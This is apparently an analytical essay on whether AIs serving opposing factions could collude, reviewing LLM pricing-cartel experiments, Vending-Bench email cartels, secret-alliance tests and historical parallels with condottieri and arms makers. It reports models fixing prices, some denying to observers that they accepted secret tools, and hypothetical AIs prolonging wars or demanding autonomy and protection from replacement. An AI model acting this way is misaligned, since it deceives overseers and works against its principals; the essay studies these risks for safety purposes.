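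Some of these problems would also affect a deal between X and Y. Their relative strength can change with every new release, and neither can easily judge the strength of a rival that works in secret. But they resemble each other more than either resembles a human army, which might help them agree on terms. Goldstein's argument therefore weakens the case that humans can outbid an alliance, but does not show that the alliance would be stable.

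An AI could also help a faction by exposing its partner. If Y approaches X with a proposal, X can report it to A and ask for a reward. A may struggle to judge the report, because a misaligned X could invent one to get rid of a competitor or win A's trust. People could understand some evidence, such as records of an AI trying to copy itself to outside machines. Yudkowsky and those who share his view expect very capable AIs to choose plans that leave no such evidence.

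Partly aligned AIs might side with humans without any reward. Some critics of the alliance argument expect AIs that partly share human aims to unite against the rest, as the democracies did in the Second World War. The comparison is weak, since the Soviet Union did much of the fighting on the Allied side and had earlier cooperated with Germany. Even so, an alliance between two AIs requires both to join, so one refusal would prevent it. If each AI independently has a 30 per cent chance of being aligned enough to refuse, the chance that both are willing to join is only 49 per cent. If the same training methods produced both AIs, they may share the same faults, and that chance could be as high as 70 per cent.

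### Agreements between the factions

The factions can also ally with each other. Suppose A and B each promise to give up AI help whenever the other side's AI withdraws. If X stops working for A, B dismisses Y, and both factions are back at 50. The AIs have no threat left because any selective withdrawal becomes a general one.

B is tempted to break its promise because, if X stops and Y offers to help B for nothing, B can have 90 in that round instead of 50. But the pact then collapses, and the AIs can leave B with 10 in every later round. B gains 40 once and loses 40 in each round after that, so it keeps its promise if it values the next round at least half as much as the present one. The AIs have to meet the same condition, so a war that is likely to end soon undermines both alliances equally.

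The two alliances differ in other respects. Governments can use treaties, inspectors and hostages, but they may be slow to respond when the other side cheats. They would also need to know whether the enemy was still using its AI, which is hard to check if the AI only gives advice. The AIs might respond faster, but they have to act without their owners' consent. If the governments have good reason to expect further rounds and can see what each other's forces are doing, their pact may be the more stable one.

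A and B could go further and settle their dispute. In the theory Goldstein uses, if two equal factions dispute a prize worth 100 and each would lose 10 by going to war, each expects 40 from fighting, so both prefer an even split. A settlement wouldn't necessarily end the AIs' leverage, because its terms depend on how each side would do in a war. If X withdrew during the talks, B could insist on much more than half. To end that leverage, the factions would need to agree on terms that held whatever their AIs did.

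The factions may also depend on X and Y to judge their chances of winning. If X tells A that A has a 0.7 probability of winning, and Y tells B the same about B, each faction expects 60 from fighting. No division of 100 gives each of them 60, so the talks fail. X and Y could prolong the war in this way without any agreement between them, as long as each benefits from a longer war.

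## Experiments on collusion between AI models

Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple learning programs can arrive at prices above the competitive level without communicating. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that agents running on GPT-4 do the same. When Fish and colleagues repeated their test with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, it still overcharged. In the main experiments of both studies, however, every seller used the same program. Two factions at war would probably use AI systems from different developers, so tests that combine different models are more useful here.

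### Four developers' models in one market

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Jun Yeong Lee (2026) simulated a market with four sellers. Each seller offered a slightly different product that cost 1 to make, and a language model set its price every round. Lee used the cheapest model from each of four companies (Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and DeepSeek) and set its reasoning to the lowest level the company allowed. Lee instructed each model to maximise its firm's long-run profit and did not mention coordination. The models could not send messages, but they saw everyone's prices for the last 20 rounds and could leave themselves short notes.

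If the sellers compete, the price should settle at about 1.33. A cartel would charge 2.05 and earn each seller about two and a half times as much. Lee measures collusion by the share of that extra profit the sellers actually earn, so competition scores zero and a perfect cartel scores 100 per cent. Lee ran each of eleven combinations of models 20 times, for 200 rounds each. These are the averages for the last 50 rounds:

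| Sellers | Share of possible collusive gain | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 35% | 2.06 | 1 of 20 |
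| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −4% | 1.55 | 3 of 20 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −11% | 1.55 | 2 of 20 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 of 20 |

In 14 of the 20 runs with four GPT sellers, prices drifted to around 3, which was so high that many customers stopped buying, so the group's negative score does not mean that they competed. GPT also kept other models from settling on stable prices. Prices stabilised in only 11 of the 100 runs that included GPT, compared with 102 of the 120 that did not.

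Mixing models did not by itself reduce collusion. Sellers in mixed markets earned 31 per cent of the possible gain on average, compared with 40 per cent in same-model markets, but a gap of that size could easily be chance. Only the market with one model of each kind was significantly less collusive than the same-model average, and half of its runs ended near the competitive level. That finding is a little fragile, because once Lee corrects for testing seven mixtures at once, it narrowly passes one statistical test (p = 0.049) and fails another (p = 0.117).

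Which models were in the market mattered more. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50. The sellers undercut one another for about 30 rounds, and then Gemini and Claude largely stopped reacting. After that, when a rival newly undercut them, they cut their own price in the next round only about a fifth of the time. The price stayed roughly where it was when they stopped reacting, and that level was higher when Gemini was present.

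Gemini raised prices for everyone but earned the least of the three models that colluded. In the market it shared with DeepSeek, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. Because of that six-cent difference, each DeepSeek seller earned more than each Gemini seller, by 28 per cent of the possible collusive gain. Across the six pairings, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude earned more than Gemini, and all three earned more than GPT. But in the market with one seller from each model, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek.

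Two AIs bargaining with two factions would find it harder to sustain such an arrangement. The products in Lee's experiment differ slightly, so a seller that charges six cents more keeps most of its customers. But the two AIs in the running example are interchangeable, so one that tolerated undercutting, as Gemini did, would lose both factions.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested this harsher kind of market, in which the cheapest seller takes every customer. Language models still kept prices high when they saw all recent prices, including their rival's, and chose one price each round. Prices fell towards the competitive level when the models instead saw a summary of their own profits and, every 25 or 50 rounds, chose a range of prices for a program to draw from. Factions at war would try to hide what they give their AIs,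 which resembles the second arrangement. But the two arrangements also differ in how the models set prices and how often, so the result does not show that secrecy alone would stop the collusion.

### Patience, data and size

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) varied the differences between sellers one at a time. Most of their agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model. The researchers made an agent patient or impatient by telling it how far ahead to count its profits, and gave some agents less data by restricting their view of competitors' past prices.

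| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | 10% |
| Two impatient agents | about 0% |
| One with more data, one with less | 7% |
| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |
| One language model, one simple learning program | 2–8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most of these results fit the theory of cartels, although the theory would not predict that prices rise when a third seller joins. The results for unequal patience and unequal data are the most encouraging for two factions. X and Y would have trouble seeing each other's terms across a front line, and one might expect its developer to replace it sooner. Still, the agents in this test were patient because they were instructed to be, and a faction could not simply set a misaligned AI's patience with a prompt.

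The result for unequal models is less comforting. When Keppo and colleagues paired a 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter one, prices ended almost as high as with two equals, though they took much longer to get there. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. This seems to conflict with the theory that a capability edge makes an alliance harder to sustain. But the larger model was only better at setting prices and had nothing better to sell, whereas an AI that gives better help in a war could use that advantage to win customers from its rival.

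Sellers can also collude by dividing a market, much as X might leave faction B to Y in return for faction A. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) looked for this in a market where two firms each decide how much of two products to make. GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash ran the firms, in three same-model pairs and three mixed pairs. A score from 0 to 4 measured how far each firm specialised beyond what competition would produce. The average over 90 runs was 3.1, and half the runs fell in the most severe category. According to Lee's review, mixed pairs colluded about as much as same-model pairs.

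Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues then tried two ways to stop the collusion. Putting rules against collusion in the models' prompts did not reliably reduce it. A system that monitored the market and automatically issued warnings, fines and suspensions cut the average score to 1.8 and the share of severe cases to 5.6 per cent. Warring factions could easily copy the first method, but the second needs an authority that can see both firms' output and punish either one. A faction can punish its own AI, but it sees little of what the enemy's AI does.

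Rules against collusion may do little, but the wording of a model's main task can matter a great deal. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the experiment by Fish and colleagues with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found weaker collusion than they had found with GPT-4. Runs ended above the competitive price 76 per cent of the time when the prompt stressed long-run profitability, but only 29 per cent of the time when it mentioned that undercutting a competitor can increase sales. Fish and colleagues had also found that worry about price wars was a likely reason for the high prices. When they rewound finished runs, added this worry to an agent's notes and reran the next step, the agent chose a higher price.

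Garra had the most success with a third seller that set its prices at random. This pushed the other two sellers' prices below the level expected from competition with such a seller. The others cannot reach an understanding with an unpredictable newcomer. A faction's own open-weight model might have a similar effect on X and Y.

### Agreements by email

In the pricing experiments so far, the models could signal to one another only through their prices or output. In Vending-Bench Arena, a test from the AI safety testing company Andon Labs, competing models can email one another while each runs a simulated vending machine business at the same location for a year.

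Models from different developers form cartels there. According to Claude World, Claude Opus 4.6 recruited an older Claude model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 into an agreement to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that when Claude Fable 5 met Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

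The agreements don't always last. In a July 2026 contest, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol competed against Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the models began coordinating after learning that their machines would compete on a busy San Francisco street. According to TechCrunch's description, quoted in Reece (2026), all three were buying drinks at $1.50, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. Once the others agreed, Sol knew it could undercut them by a cent, and it cut its own price to $2.14.

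The rules of the game may have encouraged this. According to *Andon Labs*, a reference page on the company, the prompt in an Arena test of another Claude model threatened to shut down all but the most profitable agents. If the July contest used the same rule, a cartel that enriched every agent equally would not have protected any of them from shutdown. X and Y could be in a better position, because an agreement might let both survive.

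Fable 5 also tried to gain power over another AI without treating it as an ally. It planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer and called this "a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". An AI with a small lead might likewise prefer to make its rival depend on it, which would also leave the factions with a single supplier.

Collusion has not steadily increased or decreased in newer models. An earlier post from Andon Labs, *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, reports that Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than three earlier Claude models, but still did so sometimes. In one run, its reasoning considered whether a competitor might report it for collusion, then stated that "Price coordination via messaging is allowed in this sim", and it went ahead. Since its reasoning identified the setting as a simulation, its choice is weak evidence of what it would do to real customers.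 The Arena results also come from a few runs with changing line-ups, so they show that such cartels can form but give little idea of how often they would.

### Invitations to a secret alliance

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) tested whether a model will join an alliance when offered one. Four agents play a game, and one is offered a private channel or a set of secret hints to share with a partner of its choice. The tool works only if the partner also agrees. The standard offer states that the tool is secret and unfair to the other players. Ten of twelve models accepted it at least 98 per cent of the time.

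Zeng and Rudzicz then had four small open-weight models play with the tools. In one game, players lay cards face down and say what they are, often falsely, and the next player can challenge the claim. Agents with a private channel told each other their cards and promised not to challenge each other. Their rate of challenges fell from 98 to 31 per cent, and their average score per game rose from about 10 to 32.

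Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were the two models that refused. Their refusal depended on the wording. When the offer left out the words about unfairness, Claude accepted the private channel every time and Qwen 58 per cent of the time. Four newer models also responded to the wording, though less uniformly:

| Model | Accepts a channel described as unfair | Accepts the same channel described neutrally |
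|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% |

An AI inviting another AI to act against both their owners would have no reason to call the plan unfair. A faction that tested its AI only with blatant offers could therefore overestimate how well it resists collusion.

A single model that refuses to collude can still protect everyone. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of a private channel, but only 30 per cent of its attempted alliances formed, and only 3 per cent did for the secret hints. This was mainly because it often chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner, and Claude turned down every invitation. GPT-4.1 could have asked another player in that game, whereas X can only ask Y.

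Zeng and Rudzicz also asked the four newer models whether they had accepted a tool. When an observer could check the record, the models almost always told the truth. When the observer would see only the model's public report, Sonnet 5 denied it every time, the two OpenAI models sometimes denied it, and Opus 5 never did. Of the 72 denials, 65 came from models that had kept the tool. Sonnet 5 usually denied accepting fair tools as well, so it may have been reacting to the observer more than hiding collusion. Either way, X's logs would be a more reliable guide for a faction than X's own answer about whether it has an understanding with Y.

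### Whose side the colluding models are on

A model that fixes prices is usually following instructions to make money for its principal, the person or organisation it works for. This collusion harms customers, whereas an alliance between misaligned AIs would harm the principals themselves. A model that colludes readily in a pricing test may simply be obedient, and the same obedience might stop it from betraying the faction it serves.

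The pricing tests apply more directly when the developer is the supplier. If two AI companies let their models negotiate terms with the factions, the factions are the customers. X and Y could then keep their demands high without being misaligned, since each would be earning money for its developer. Lee's results suggest this could happen even if X and Y exchanged no messages.

In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing betrayal. Their agents work as a team with a common goal, such as arranging patient transfers between hospitals or dividing up software tasks, but two of them also get a private channel. Nakamura and colleagues check whether the channel improves the pair's results relative to the rest of the team's, and have another model judge whether the pair's messages look collusive.

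In 11 of 19 models, the pair gained an advantage without being asked to, but random variation alone would produce a gain in about half the models. The judge saw a clear rise in collusive talk in only two. When the prompt told the pair to maximise its own joint reward, it gained an advantage in 15 models. Some pairs planned in their messages to collude but then often chose actions that did not carry out the plan. The agents were all on one side, and most teams used a single model throughout, so the experiment can't show whether an AI would join forces with its principal's enemy.

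Other studies give an agent a principal and an opponent, but they test for a different failure. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) have an agent act for one party while talking to another whose interests may conflict, such as a vendor in a negotiation. The agent can fail by leaking information or giving in to pressure, or by becoming so guarded that it refuses its own principal's reasonable requests. The two remedies they tried reduced one kind of failure but worsened the other. *Loyal Agents* (2026) trains agents not to reveal facts that an opponent could exploit. In both studies, disloyalty helps the other side, so one principal's loss is likely to be the other's gain, whereas an alliance between the AIs would harm both principals.

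*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) bears on whether two AIs could trust each other. It argues that an AI agent's promise is worth little by itself because people can start and stop agents at will, so agents have no lasting reputation. In its bargaining task, self-interested agents can therefore write contracts. Such tools are meant for honest commerce, but they could also make an alliance between AIs more credible. However, the agents in the task are supposed to pursue their users' interests, so their cooperation would not betray those users.

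None of these experiments lets agents with opposing principals gain together at both principals' expense, and no published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to test this directly. The existing tests also differ from a war, in some ways that would make collusion more likely in war and others that would make it less likely. Lee's models were cheap and barely reasoned before answering, whereas an army would want the strongest model available and might get one that was much better at spotting a chance to cooperate. Two hundred rounds with no announced end give a cartel plenty of time to form, but a faction may bargain with its AI only a few times. Agents in the Arena can email each other freely, while an enemy's network may be unreachable. Nobody is really harmed when a vending machine loses a price war, but an AI that misjudged its partner in a real war could lose the machines it runs on.

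In a direct test, two models from different developers could advise opposing sides in a simulated conflict, and each could ask its own side for something that side would rather not grant, such as wider permissions or a promise not to replace it. Researchers could then see whether the demands rose when the two models could communicate. The test would be simple to set up, but it would be hard to give the models a reason to make demands. If researchers prompt a model to seek autonomy and it does, it is following instructions, and the result is weak evidence about betrayal. Without such a prompt, current models may not want anything enough to bargain for it, and a test in which they made no demands would not show what a more ambitious AI would do.

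## Italian mercenary captains and the charge of collusion

Experiments on language models can't show whether helpers on opposite sides of a war would put their shared interests ahead of their employers'. In the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries, Italian states suspected their own armies of doing this. For many of their wars they hired condottieri, captains who raised companies of soldiers and supplied them under a contract called a condotta. *The Florentine Army in the Age of the Companies of Adventure* (Caferro, 2018) summarizes the usual account, in which states relied mainly on their own men in the thirteenth century, then on mercenary bands, and by the fifteenth century on powerful individual captains, a few of whom took over the states they served.

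*Fighting Businessmen* (Hukill, 2025) explains that Milan, Venice, Florence and the papacy all competed for these captains. A captain could leave an employer who broke the contract, and early contracts often ran for only a few months, so captains were regularly free to change sides. Gianfrancesco Gonzaga, a fairly ordinary captain, had a retainer of 7,000 ducats a year from the pope. When the pope failed to pay, Gonzaga opened talks with Florence, but they reached no agreement. Seven years later he was working for Florence, and he ended his career with the Duke of Ferrara.

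Italy had dozens of mercenary captains, but an employer who needed a large army had far fewer to choose from. Niccolò Machiavelli, a Florentine official and historian, reports in his *History of Florence* that by 1433 almost all the soldiers in Italy followed one of two parties. Francesco Sforza led one, and Niccolò Piccinino and Niccolò Fortebraccio led the other, which had grown up around an earlier captain, Braccio da Montone.

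### What the captains could demand

Queen Joan II of Naples nearly lost her kingdom in the gap between two captains, even though the second was as good as the first. Sforza's father, who commanded her army, quit without warning to help the pope put pressure on her. She hired Braccio, who had an equal reputation, but she was defenceless in the meantime and also turned to King Alfonso of Aragon, whom she adopted as her heir. Alfonso soon tried to seize her fortresses, and she took the elder Sforza back to drive him out.

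Captains could also threaten an employer directly. When Milan and its enemies made peace in 1433, both mercenary parties turned on Pope Eugenius IV. No other ruler wanted to go back to war for his sake, so the pope gave Sforza the March of Ancona, a large territory on the Adriatic, and made him standard-bearer of the Church. Fortebraccio also won land from the pope under a later truce. The two captains did not need to cooperate to win these gains, and they spent months fighting each other.

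In 1441 Piccinino demanded the city of Piacenza from his employer, Filippo Maria Visconti, the Duke of Milan, and got nothing. He was fighting Sforza, who was then in Venetian service and had besieged the castle of Martinengo. Piccinino had cut off Sforza's supplies so effectively that Sforza could neither stay nor safely retreat. Machiavelli writes that Piccinino made his demand when victory seemed certain. He complained that his long service had not earned him enough land for a grave, and he threatened to abandon the campaign if the duke refused.

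The duke made peace instead. He secretly offered Sforza his daughter Bianca in marriage, with the city of Cremona as her dowry, and ordered Piccinino to accept a truce. Piccinino protested until the duke threatened to hand him over to his own soldiers and his enemies.

Piccinino could demand only the difference between what victory was worth to the duke and what the best peace on offer was worth, but he seems to have judged his leverage by the value of victory alone. Sforza was close to defeat and had every reason to accept a peace. Machiavelli attributes the duke's decision to anger at Piccinino's insolence, but he was writing some eighty years later and despised mercenaries, so the motive is uncertain. It is clear, though, that the duke gave a city to Sforza, the enemy's captain, to avoid giving one to Piccinino. An AI that asks for too much in the middle of a war might likewise push its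 faction into a settlement, which might benefit the AI on the other side.

The marriage also gave Sforza a claim to Milan. After the duke died in 1447, the Milanese hired Sforza to fight Venice. He beat the Venetians at Caravaggio and then joined them against Milan, as Machiavelli recounts in *The Prince*. The city had other captains, including two of Piccinino's sons, but they could not save it, and Sforza became duke in 1450. His land and marriage had put him in a stronger position for his next bargain, much as servers could for an AI.

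### How employers protected themselves

One precaution was to employ several captains at once. When Florence and the pope fought Piccinino at Anghiari in 1440, three captains held different parts of the allied line. If one had refused to fight, the others would still have had troops on the field.

Employers also began to pay captains in peacetime. Colish (1998), in *Machiavelli's Art of War*, notes that from the middle of the fifteenth century most Italian states except Florence kept standing mercenary forces on regular pay. Michael Mallett, whom Colish calls the foremost military historian of Renaissance Italy, also emphasises this shift from short contracts to lasting service. A captain paid in peacetime has less reason to prolong a war or to attack a neighbour once the war ends.

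Grants of land, or fiefs, gave a captain something to lose. After the peace of 1441, the pope and Piccinino attacked Sforza's territory in the March of Ancona, and Sforza had to ask Venice and Florence for troops and money. His land made him more dependent on his allies, but it also made him a ruler with his own army.

Civilian supervisors, called commissaries, travelled with the army to watch the captains. The commissaries could report misconduct but often couldn't stop it. After the victory at Anghiari, Machiavelli writes, the Florentine commissaries ordered a pursuit, and not one captain or soldier obeyed. The troops said they had to look after their plunder and their wounded. The next day they took the plunder to Arezzo without permission, and they freed captured cavalrymen the commissaries wanted to hold. By the time the troops came back, Piccinino had escaped.

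Venice went furthest with Francesco Bussone, known as Carmagnola. He had reconquered much of Lombardy for the Duke of Milan before he changed sides and won important victories for Venice. Later his campaigns slowed, and he stayed in contact with the duke. In 1432 the Venetian government invited him to the city for consultations, arrested him and had him beheaded after a secret trial.

According to *The Prince*, Venice executed Carmagnola because it no longer expected to win under him but feared that dismissing him might lose it the territory he had conquered. A dismissed captain could also take his skill and his knowledge of Venetian plans to Milan. This risk creates a stronger lock-in than the cost of finding a replacement, because the enemy may gain the captain the employer loses.

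Executions may have frightened other captains into loyalty, but employers could order them without proof of disloyalty. Florence executed its general Paolo Vitelli in 1499 without evidence, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Machiavelli's take on mercenaries*. If an employer executes captains on suspicion, even a loyal one has a reason to leave at the first sign of mistrust.

### Machiavelli's accusation

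Machiavelli blamed collusion among mercenaries for why states paid so much and won so little. The captains and the minor lords who fought for hire, he wrote, had "such an understanding among themselves" that both sides in a war usually lost. In his account, wars began without fear, continued without danger and ended without loss. The younger Florentine historian Francesco Guicciardini made some of the same complaints. He accused captains of squeezing their employers at every opportunity, drawing pay for soldiers they didn't have and moving restlessly from one employer to another. But he also described them as full of rivalry and hatred for one another, which fits poorly with a general conspiracy.

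The best-known evidence for the charge is Machiavelli's account of Anghiari. He says the battle lasted four hours and one man died, trampled after falling from his horse. He reports three deaths at Zagonara, a heavy Florentine defeat in 1424, all by drowning in mud.

Both figures are probably far too low. Beach Combing (2014), in *The Myth of Unbloody Zagonora*, puts the dead at Anghiari at about 900 but gives no source for the number. The case against Machiavelli's account of Zagonara is better documented. Some 20,000 men took part in the campaign, one chronicler called the result a miserable slaughter, and a letter from the time names two commanders killed "and many others". Beach Combing suggests that writers tended to record the deaths of officers and leave out ordinary soldiers, which would explain why the histories give only three deaths for the battle.

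Machiavelli also wanted Florence to replace its mercenaries with a citizen militia, and accounts of harmless battles made the mercenaries look useless. Colish writes that specialists in Renaissance warfare have amply confirmed that he neglected the military practice of his own day. His version lasted partly because it suited later readers. Caferro's *The Nineteenth Century Memory of Renaissance Italian Warfare* (2015) describes how historians during the struggle for Italian unification saw the mercenary period as a decline that ended in foreign conquest, and recognised their own country's situation in it.

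Modern historians do not claim that these wars were as deadly as the great battles in France, and Hukill accepts that deaths were comparatively few. But Kennedy (2006), in *Rethinking the Role of the Condottieri on the Bloodless and Bloody Battlefields*, reports that casualties could exceed 25 per cent once the captains committed to a battle.

Even in Machiavelli's account, the battle of Anghiari does not look staged. The Florentine government believed Piccinino would soon have to leave Tuscany, so it had told its commissaries to avoid a battle. Piccinino attacked anyway, hoping to catch the camp unprepared, and nearly did, because many of the men had taken off their armour or wandered away in the heat. Machiavelli attributes the lack of deaths to heavy armour and to the safety of anyone who surrendered, and does not mention a deal between the commanders.

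### Why captains fought cautiously

If opposing captains did avoid hard fighting, they may have done so without colluding. A captain made his living by hiring out his company's horses, equipment and trained men, and a victory with heavy losses could leave him with little to offer the next employer. Two captains who each reasoned this way would avoid battle for months without communicating. Hukill quotes a diplomat who watched Milan and Florence at war in 1390 and said that neither side wanted to test itself in combat "because in battles one runs risks".

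Employers often wanted caution too. Hukill argues that the merchant cities used mercenaries to keep wars small and to spare their own craftsmen and traders. If so, employers were paying for some of the behaviour that Machiavelli condemned.

The custom of ransom explains other parts of the pattern. Soldiers could sell back only live prisoners, so they had a financial reason to accept surrenders. Troops often stripped their prisoners of horses and armour and let them go. The defeated captain then needed money to re-equip them, and the winning troops wanted a bonus before they would march again. Machiavelli complains that a victory therefore drained the winner's treasury while the loser was soon back in the field, as Piccinino repeatedly was. Each soldier's wish for plunder prolonged the wars and kept both rulers paying, without any captain having to arrange it.

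Friendly relations between enemies are equally ambiguous evidence of collusion. When Braccio da Montone lay wounded and captured in 1424, his captors let his soldiers visit him day and night and offered him food and medical care, which he refused. Hukill suggests that captor and captive might have expected to serve the same employer the next season. Such men could easily have made a secret bargain, but they also had good reasons to treat each other well without one.

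A better test is whether a captain passed up an advantage that he could have taken safely. A captain protecting his company attacks when the odds are good, whereas a member of a cartel holds back even then. In 1441 Piccinino crossed the river Adda in midwinter, surprised and captured 2,000 of Sforza's cavalry, and in the spring trapped Sforza's army at Martinengo. This is hard to reconcile with a standing agreement between the two most powerful captains in Italy. They met often and their rivalry had no fixed end, which are conditions that help a cartel last, but short contracts and frequent changes of side worked against one.

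The victors' refusal to pursue Piccinino after Anghiari comes closer to what Machiavelli alleged, because it let a beaten enemy recover. But they had valuable plunder to protect, and that alone could explain the refusal.

The evidence is clearer that a captain could have a motive to spare the enemy's ruler. In 1440, when Sforza was winning for Venice, the Duke of Milan sent an envoy to warn him that if the duke were ruined, Sforza would be the first to suffer, because Venice and Florence would no longer need him. Sforza answered coolly. He knew that the talks had alarmed the Venetians, so he fought with unusual energy to reassure them, although Machiavelli adds that his ambition and their suspicion soon slowed the campaign. Because the offer came from the duke, Sforza could have accepted it without any understanding with Piccinino, Milan's captain. A misaligned AI that expects to lose its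 value after a decisive victory would have the same reason to keep its faction from winning.

Two factions whose AIs both advised delay, or both asked for more computing power in the same week, would therefore have reason to suspect a pact but no proof of one. Records of contact between the AIs, or an AI passing up a safe victory, would be stronger evidence. Even without a pact, the factions would still face their AIs' demands. Sforza and Fortebraccio won territory from the pope while they were at war with each other, and Venice could not safely dismiss Carmagnola even though it had other captains to hire.

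## Arms makers between the world wars and the Nye Committee

Large arms companies depended on their own governments for orders, much as an AI system can depend on the faction that runs it, yet some made agreements with companies that supplied rival governments. Italian rulers rarely had documents to prove their suspicion that opposing captains had an understanding, but in the 1930s a US Senate committee obtained many of the arms companies' letters, and an American court later examined some of the contracts.

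The Senate inquiry grew out of disillusionment with the First World War. Spartacus Educational's *Munitions Investigating Committee* recounts that in 1933 Dorothy Detzer, of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, asked three senators to start one. One of them, Gerald Nye, a Republican from North Dakota, submitted a resolution in February 1934. The same year, Helmuth Engelbrecht and Frank Hanighen published *Merchants of Death*, a bestseller about the arms companies' methods and wartime profits. The American Conservative's article of the same name describes the book as even-tempered. Nye was less even-tempered, according to the U.S. Senate's article, also titled *Merchants of Death*, and promised to show that war was "a matter of profit for the few". His seven-member committee opened its hearings in September 1934 and questioned more than 200 witnesses over the next 18 months.

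Critics accused the arms makers of arming both sides, secretly sharing out markets with their supposed rivals, and stirring up wars to increase demand. Some of these charges are much better supported than others.

### Selling to both sides

Companies hardly denied selling to both sides. In the Chaco War of the 1930s, the British company Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) supplied Paraguay while another British company, Vickers, supplied Bolivia, according to Arming All Sides' *The Arms Trade on Trial* (2014). ICI's chairman, Sir Harry McGowan, admitted selling chemicals to both China and Japan while they were fighting, and told a British inquiry, "I have no objection to selling to both sides."

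The Nye Committee's *Report of the Special Committee on Investigation of the Munitions Industry* (1936) shows how salesmen used one side's purchase to get an order from the other. Boeing's agent in China sold ten aircraft to the government in Canton and called the deal "quite a stimulant" to sales to the rival government in Nanking. A Vickers agent who had just won a huge order from Peru boasted that he would sell Chile twice as much.

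A seller could make Bolivia order machine guns by warning that Paraguay would get them otherwise, but only because the guns were scarce. The sole supplier in the running example relies on the same threat.

Such sales sometimes hurt the seller's own country. At Gallipoli in 1915, Turkish troops used munitions from British firms against British soldiers. Sir Maurice Hankey, the Cabinet Secretary, defended the practice by arguing that a country that arms its enemies will understand the weapons they use against it.

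### Sharing out the market

Before the First World War, steelmakers in Britain, France, Germany and the United States pooled their patents on hardened armour plate through the Harvey United Steel Company, even as their governments competed to build battleships. Submarine builders made a longer-lasting arrangement. *Building Submarines for Russia in Burrard Inlet* describes how the American company Electric Boat, which owned the submarine designer John Holland's patents, licensed them to Vickers in 1900.

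The terms between Electric Boat and Vickers came out on the first day of the Senate hearings. Papers Past's *Munition Trade Secrets*, a newspaper report from that week, describes a world divided into submarine territories, with America reserved for Electric Boat and the British Empire for Vickers. Electric Boat received 3 per cent of what Vickers earned from the patents. Vickers officials urged secrecy, and when money ran short, one suggested that it might be wise "to freeze out the war-time builders".

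How much Vickers paid is uncertain. The Senate committee heard a figure of £28,467 per boat. According to Hansard (1934), the record of debates in the British Parliament, the First Lord of the Admiralty thought this quite wrong, because a reported total of £444,000 over 167 boats came to only about £2,650 each. He also said that the Admiralty, which was buying submarines from Vickers, was not a party to the company's agreement with a foreign firm and did not know its exact terms.

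The evidence on explosives is fuller, because the US government sued ICI and the American company Du Pont for dividing world markets. The judge's opinion, *United States v. Imperial Chemical Industries* (Ryan, 1951), traces their agreements back to the 1890s. ICI took over the British side of these agreements when it absorbed the explosives company Nobel in 1926.

| Date | Main terms | What happened next |
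|---|---|---|
| 1897 | For high explosives, American companies get the United States, Mexico, much of Central America, Colombia and Venezuela. British and German companies get most of the rest of the world. Both groups share profits equally in the rest of South America. | The companies cancelled it in 1906 |
| 1907 | Much the same territories, now as exclusive licences to use each other's patents and secret processes. Each side pays the other half of any increase in its profits. | Du Pont's lawyers had it cancelled in 1913 |
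| 1914 | A draft with the same territories | Nobody signed it, but Du Pont and Nobel followed it during the war |
| 1920 | Patent licences between Du Pont and Nobel, without the Germans | A similar agreement replaced it in 1926 |
| 1925 | For military explosives in Europe, Du Pont has priority in nitrocellulose powder, and Nobel in TNT and nitroglycerine powders. Nobel may sell 300 tons of nitrocellulose powder a year. | Three more agreements on the same trade followed |
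| 1929 | Patent licences for a wide range of chemical products | The companies made another agreement in 1939 |

The 1897 agreement had a separate rule for military powder. If the US government asked a European company for a price, the company had to find out what the American companies were charging and could not go below it. The American companies made the same promise about sales to every other government. A government could therefore seek a competing offer from across the Atlantic, but it would not get a lower price. Two AIs could similarly weaken their factions' outside options by agreeing that neither would offer the other's faction better terms.

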